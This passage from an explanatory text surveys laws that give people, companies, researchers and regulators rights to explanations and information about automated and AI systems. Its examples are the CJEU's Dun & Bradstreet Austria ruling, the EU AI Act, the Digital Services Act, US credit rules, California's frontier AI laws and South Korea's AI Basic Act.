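Selbst and Powles (2017) replied with two arguments in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. The stronger is that information is meaningful only if it helps someone without technical training to use her rights, for instance by contesting a refusal. They also doubted that the two kinds of account can be kept apart, since a person who knows how a system works and which data went in can work out why it produced a particular result. That is true of Rudin's three rules but much less true of the loan network, where a general account complete enough for this would include all 12,100 weights.

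### How the Court of Justice answered

The EU's highest court settled much of the dispute in a case about a phone contract. A mobile operator refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment rated her a bad risk. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

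An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency owed CK more information. The agency provided none, and the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again. An expert told the next court that she needed her data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To check all this, she would also need a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

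In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated decision-making worked and its result. The court reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles did, that people can't properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

The court also said that the explanation must set out the procedure and principles "actually applied", briefly and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of her data the system used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is short and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse anyone from explaining it. In a case like CK's, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Wachter and Mittelstadt,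 with Chris Russell, had recommended such explanations soon after the original dispute, partly because an organisation can produce them without opening the black box.

The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. A plausible letter that the bank had a chatbot write would not comply if it didn't match what the network computed. The court also said that if the agency really had rated CK well in one assessment and badly in another, it had to explain the difference.

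However, an explanation based on changed data can be true but incomplete. The bank could tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with €8,000 less debt, without mentioning that a different birthplace would also have been enough. Since she is entitled to know which of her data the system used, she should at least learn that birthplace was among them. But she probably wouldn't find out if the network used her postcode as a proxy for birthplace.

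### Who decides about trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if doing so would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice found that such a blanket rule conflicts with the GDPR. An organisation that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data has to hand the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

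This takes the decision away from the party that benefits from secrecy, much as Cofone and Strandburg recommended. It also lets a judge check an explanation against a list of other people's scores without sending the list to CK. But the judge needs somebody who can tell whether the explanation matches the model. The process was also slow, taking more than five years to get from the first Austrian ruling to the European one in a dispute over a contract worth €120 a year.

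The right is also limited to decisions made solely by automated means. In an earlier case, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the court held that a credit agency's score is itself such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the GDPR by having someone else calculate the score it relies on. But if its loan officer really reconsiders each application, the applicant loses this particular right.

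The law may still change. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of a larger package. Lawmakers were still negotiating those amendments when the package's AI provisions took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### The AI Act's right to explanation

The EU's AI Act covers some of the decisions that the GDPR misses. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, even if a human makes the decision. High-risk uses include credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful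 explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

Under this wording, the bank has to say what part the score played in its decision, but it isn't explicitly required to say how the network arrived at the score. A bank whose officers always follow the network might answer that the network scored her at 0.794 and that the bank refuses anyone above 0.7. Courts will have to decide whether that answer is "meaningful".

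AlgoSoc argues that the article may have little practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and is secondary to the GDPR. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it adds little for fully automated decisions, which the GDPR already covers. It could matter more to people who receive a refusal signed by an official, since they often can't use the GDPR right.

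They will have to wait, however. Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, the date Austria's social affairs ministry had given consumers in a manual (Sozialministerium, 2025). But an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), had come into force a week earlier. It postponed the rules for these high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendment doesn't postpone Article 86, but it postpones the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The most natural reading is that nobody can use the right until those rules apply.

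Even then, older systems will largely be exempt. The rules will cover a private company's existing high-risk system only if its design changes significantly after that date, so a bank that installs its loan network in 2026 and makes no such change may never have to explain its decisions under Article 86. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring their systems into line, by which time the fruit picker could have spent four more winters making claims.

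### What developers must document

The act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately. *Article 53*, also in the European Commission's text, gives different information to different recipients:

- The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and national authorities can ask for technical documentation of how the developer trained and tested the model and what the tests found.
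- Companies that build products on the model get enough information for "a good understanding" of what it can and can't do, subject to trade secrets.
- The public gets a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training.

Developers of open-source models must provide the first two only if a model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk. They must provide the public summary in either case, and it covers information that the weights don't reveal. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2027 as the compliance deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025.

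Like a model card, none of these documents has to explain how the model turns a prompt into an answer.

### What the AI Office can see for itself

The AI Office can examine models directly instead of relying on documents. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts these among the most far-reaching powers that any government has claimed over the most advanced AI.

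Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand source code, weights and access to the computers that run the model. It can inspect and modify the model's internal state during use, as researchers do when they switch off neurons. It can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and it can make the company turn off logging so that the company can't watch what the inspectors test. The Commission may use outside experts, who must keep business secrets confidential, but it must first consider whether they have had contracts with the developer in the past year.

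METR's investigators had none of these powers at OpenAI. But it isn't clear that the Commission could have examined the main model in that case either. The act mainly concerns models that companies place on the EU market, and it may not cover an experimental model that stays inside a company.

The July amendment gave the AI Office further powers over products such as chatbots, where one company usually makes both the model and the system around it. The office may enter business premises, question staff, and order a company to provide access to its system and "explanations relating to" it. A company that gives incomplete explanations during a formally ordered inspection can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income. The European Parliament and Council also confirmed that bodies responsible for fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documentation through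 the regulator that supervises the system.

### What researchers can request

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers their own right to request data, but only from very large online platforms and search engines. Under Article 40, approved researchers can use this right to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. The detailed rules came into force on 29 October 2025, according to *Technical conditions and procedures under which providers of very large online platforms*, from Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission.

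"Data" has a broad meaning in those rules, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025). Researchers can ask what individual users saw, which data the platform used to personalise recommendations, what tests of new features found, and how its moderation systems changed over time. The platform must also supply the documentation researchers need to understand the data. Commercial reasons don't automatically justify a refusal, but they may justify stricter security, such as making researchers work on the platform's own secure computers.

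This would answer some of Seaver's questions about how engineers adjust a recommender, because test results and change logs record some of those adjustments. It wouldn't help many of the people who have opened systems so far, because applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. A journalist working for a newspaper normally wouldn't qualify.

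It is too early to judge how well the scheme works. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. The Commission had also issued its first fine, against X, while enforcing a separate duty to give researchers access to public data.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

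The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but since the 1970s lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons, whether a person or a computer made the decision. The lender can't just say that her score was too low.

The official commentary on Regulation B says the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It also accepts different ways of choosing the reasons. A lender that gives points for each factor may compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. Suppose she and the two comparison groups have these points:

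| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 12 | 20 | 22 |
| Missed payments | 15 | 18 | 28 |
| Years at address | 5 | 9 | 8 |

She loses the most points on debts (8) when compared with applicants who narrowly passed, but on missed payments (13) when compared with all applicants. Two lawful letters about the same refusal could therefore give different main reasons, much as SHAP gives different results for different reference points. The comparison with applicants who narrowly passed is probably more useful to someone who wants to reapply.

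A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so a lender that uses one needs another way to find the reasons for its decision. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees many lenders, said that lenders may not use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The bureau also warned that lenders who rely on approximate explanation methods must be able to check the accuracy of those methods. A later administration can withdraw the circular, but the duty to give reasons would remain because it comes from the act.

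Outside credit decisions, people in the United States often have to rely on narrower laws or on constitutional arguments. Loomis's constitutional argument didn't get him the COMPAS formula.

### American rules for developers

Two Californian laws that took effect on 1 January 2026 require developers to publish information. One of them, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. They may remove trade secrets or security-sensitive details from published documents, but they must describe and justify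 the removals as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

The other law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover, among other things, where the data came from and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. Neither law gives the state a right to run a model or examine its weights, so officials mostly learn what a developer chose to test and what it reports.

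Three proposals before Congress would go further, according to the news site Transformer in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up evaluations of advanced models and a regulator within the Commerce Department, and would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

The three federal proposals differ in how much leverage they would give the government over access. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a company that withheld what the regulator needed might be unable to sell its product. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside the companies. This arrangement comes closest to the employee-level access the European Commission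 can demand, and it might reveal problems before a release. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. In the meantime, the federal government depends largely on voluntary commitments, such as the audits that six companies have promised.

### South Korea's exception for what is not feasible

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, people affected by AI should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind a result, but only as far as is technically and reasonably possible. Providers of high-impact systems, including those used for loan screening, must also have a plan for explaining results, as far as is technically feasible.

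This reflects the state of the technology more accurately than a law written as if every result had a readable reason. It also gives companies an argument that the European court rejected. A lender could choose a model it can't explain and then plead that an explanation isn't feasible. Much will depend on whether regulators ask what was feasible for that model or what would have been feasible with a simpler one.

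### Who may obtain what

| Claimant | What they may obtain | From whom | Main exception or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person judged by a computer alone (EU) | The procedure and principles actually applied | Organisation responsible for the decision or the decisive score | An authority or court may limit access to protect secrets or other people's data |
| Person affected by a high-risk system (EU) | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Organisation that used the system | Probably unusable before December 2027; many older systems exempt |
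| Refused credit applicant (US) | The specific principal reasons | Lender | Lender needn't say how or why a factor counted |
| Person affected by AI (South Korea) | The main criteria and principles behind a result | Organisation that provides the AI | Only as far as technically and reasonably possible |
| Company building on a general-purpose model (EU) | Information about capabilities and limitations | Developer | Trade secrets; most open-source models |
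| AI Office (EU) | Documentation, code, weights and employee-level access | Developer of a general-purpose model | Access must suit the purpose of the evaluation |
| Approved researchers (EU) | Data relevant to systemic risks | Very large platforms and search engines | Data the company doesn't have or can't access |
| Public (EU) | Summary of training content | Developer of a general-purpose model | No right to the data themselves |
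| Public (California) | Risk plans, release reports and training-data summaries | Developers | Large developers may redact secrets from risk documents |

The table leaves out laws on public records, which can give anyone access to a government's system. Spain's Supreme Court relied on such a right of access when it ordered the release of BOSCO's source code.

### When the developer has no explanation

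A developer can always comply with a duty to keep records, because it knows or could have written down what data it used and which tests it ran. But the duties to give reasons under the GDPR, the American credit rules and the AI Office's power to order explanations all assume that someone can say why a system did what it did.

Although the law can't make a company know something, it can penalize ignorance. If the vendor truthfully tells the bank that nobody knows why the network refused an applicant, the bank still breaks the law in both Europe and the United States unless it finds out enough to answer her. It can usually do this by rerunning her application with different answers. Rao's warning that regulation may demand the impossible has little force here, since the European court didn't require a short program that reproduces every score.

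If the bank still can't give accurate reasons, it has to decide in some other way. It could buy a readable model. In the United States, it could also adopt the arrangement Buijsman proposes, in which the network can approve applications but not refuse them, because the bank must give reasons only when it refuses credit. In Europe, however, if a human makes the decision, the applicant may lose her right under the GDPR before she can use the one in the AI Act.

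The Digital Services Act has a more careful procedure for missing information. When a platform says it can't supply the data a researcher wants, the European Commission expects the regulator to check whether the data are really unavailable, for instance because they don't exist, and whether the problem is permanent or temporary. Regulators could apply the same checks to explanations, so that a company that says nobody understands its model would have to show what it had tried.

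None of the laws described here currently requires a developer to try to explain its models' behaviour. The AI Office can have experts examine a model's weights, but they may not be able to explain its behaviour if the developer's own researchers couldn't.
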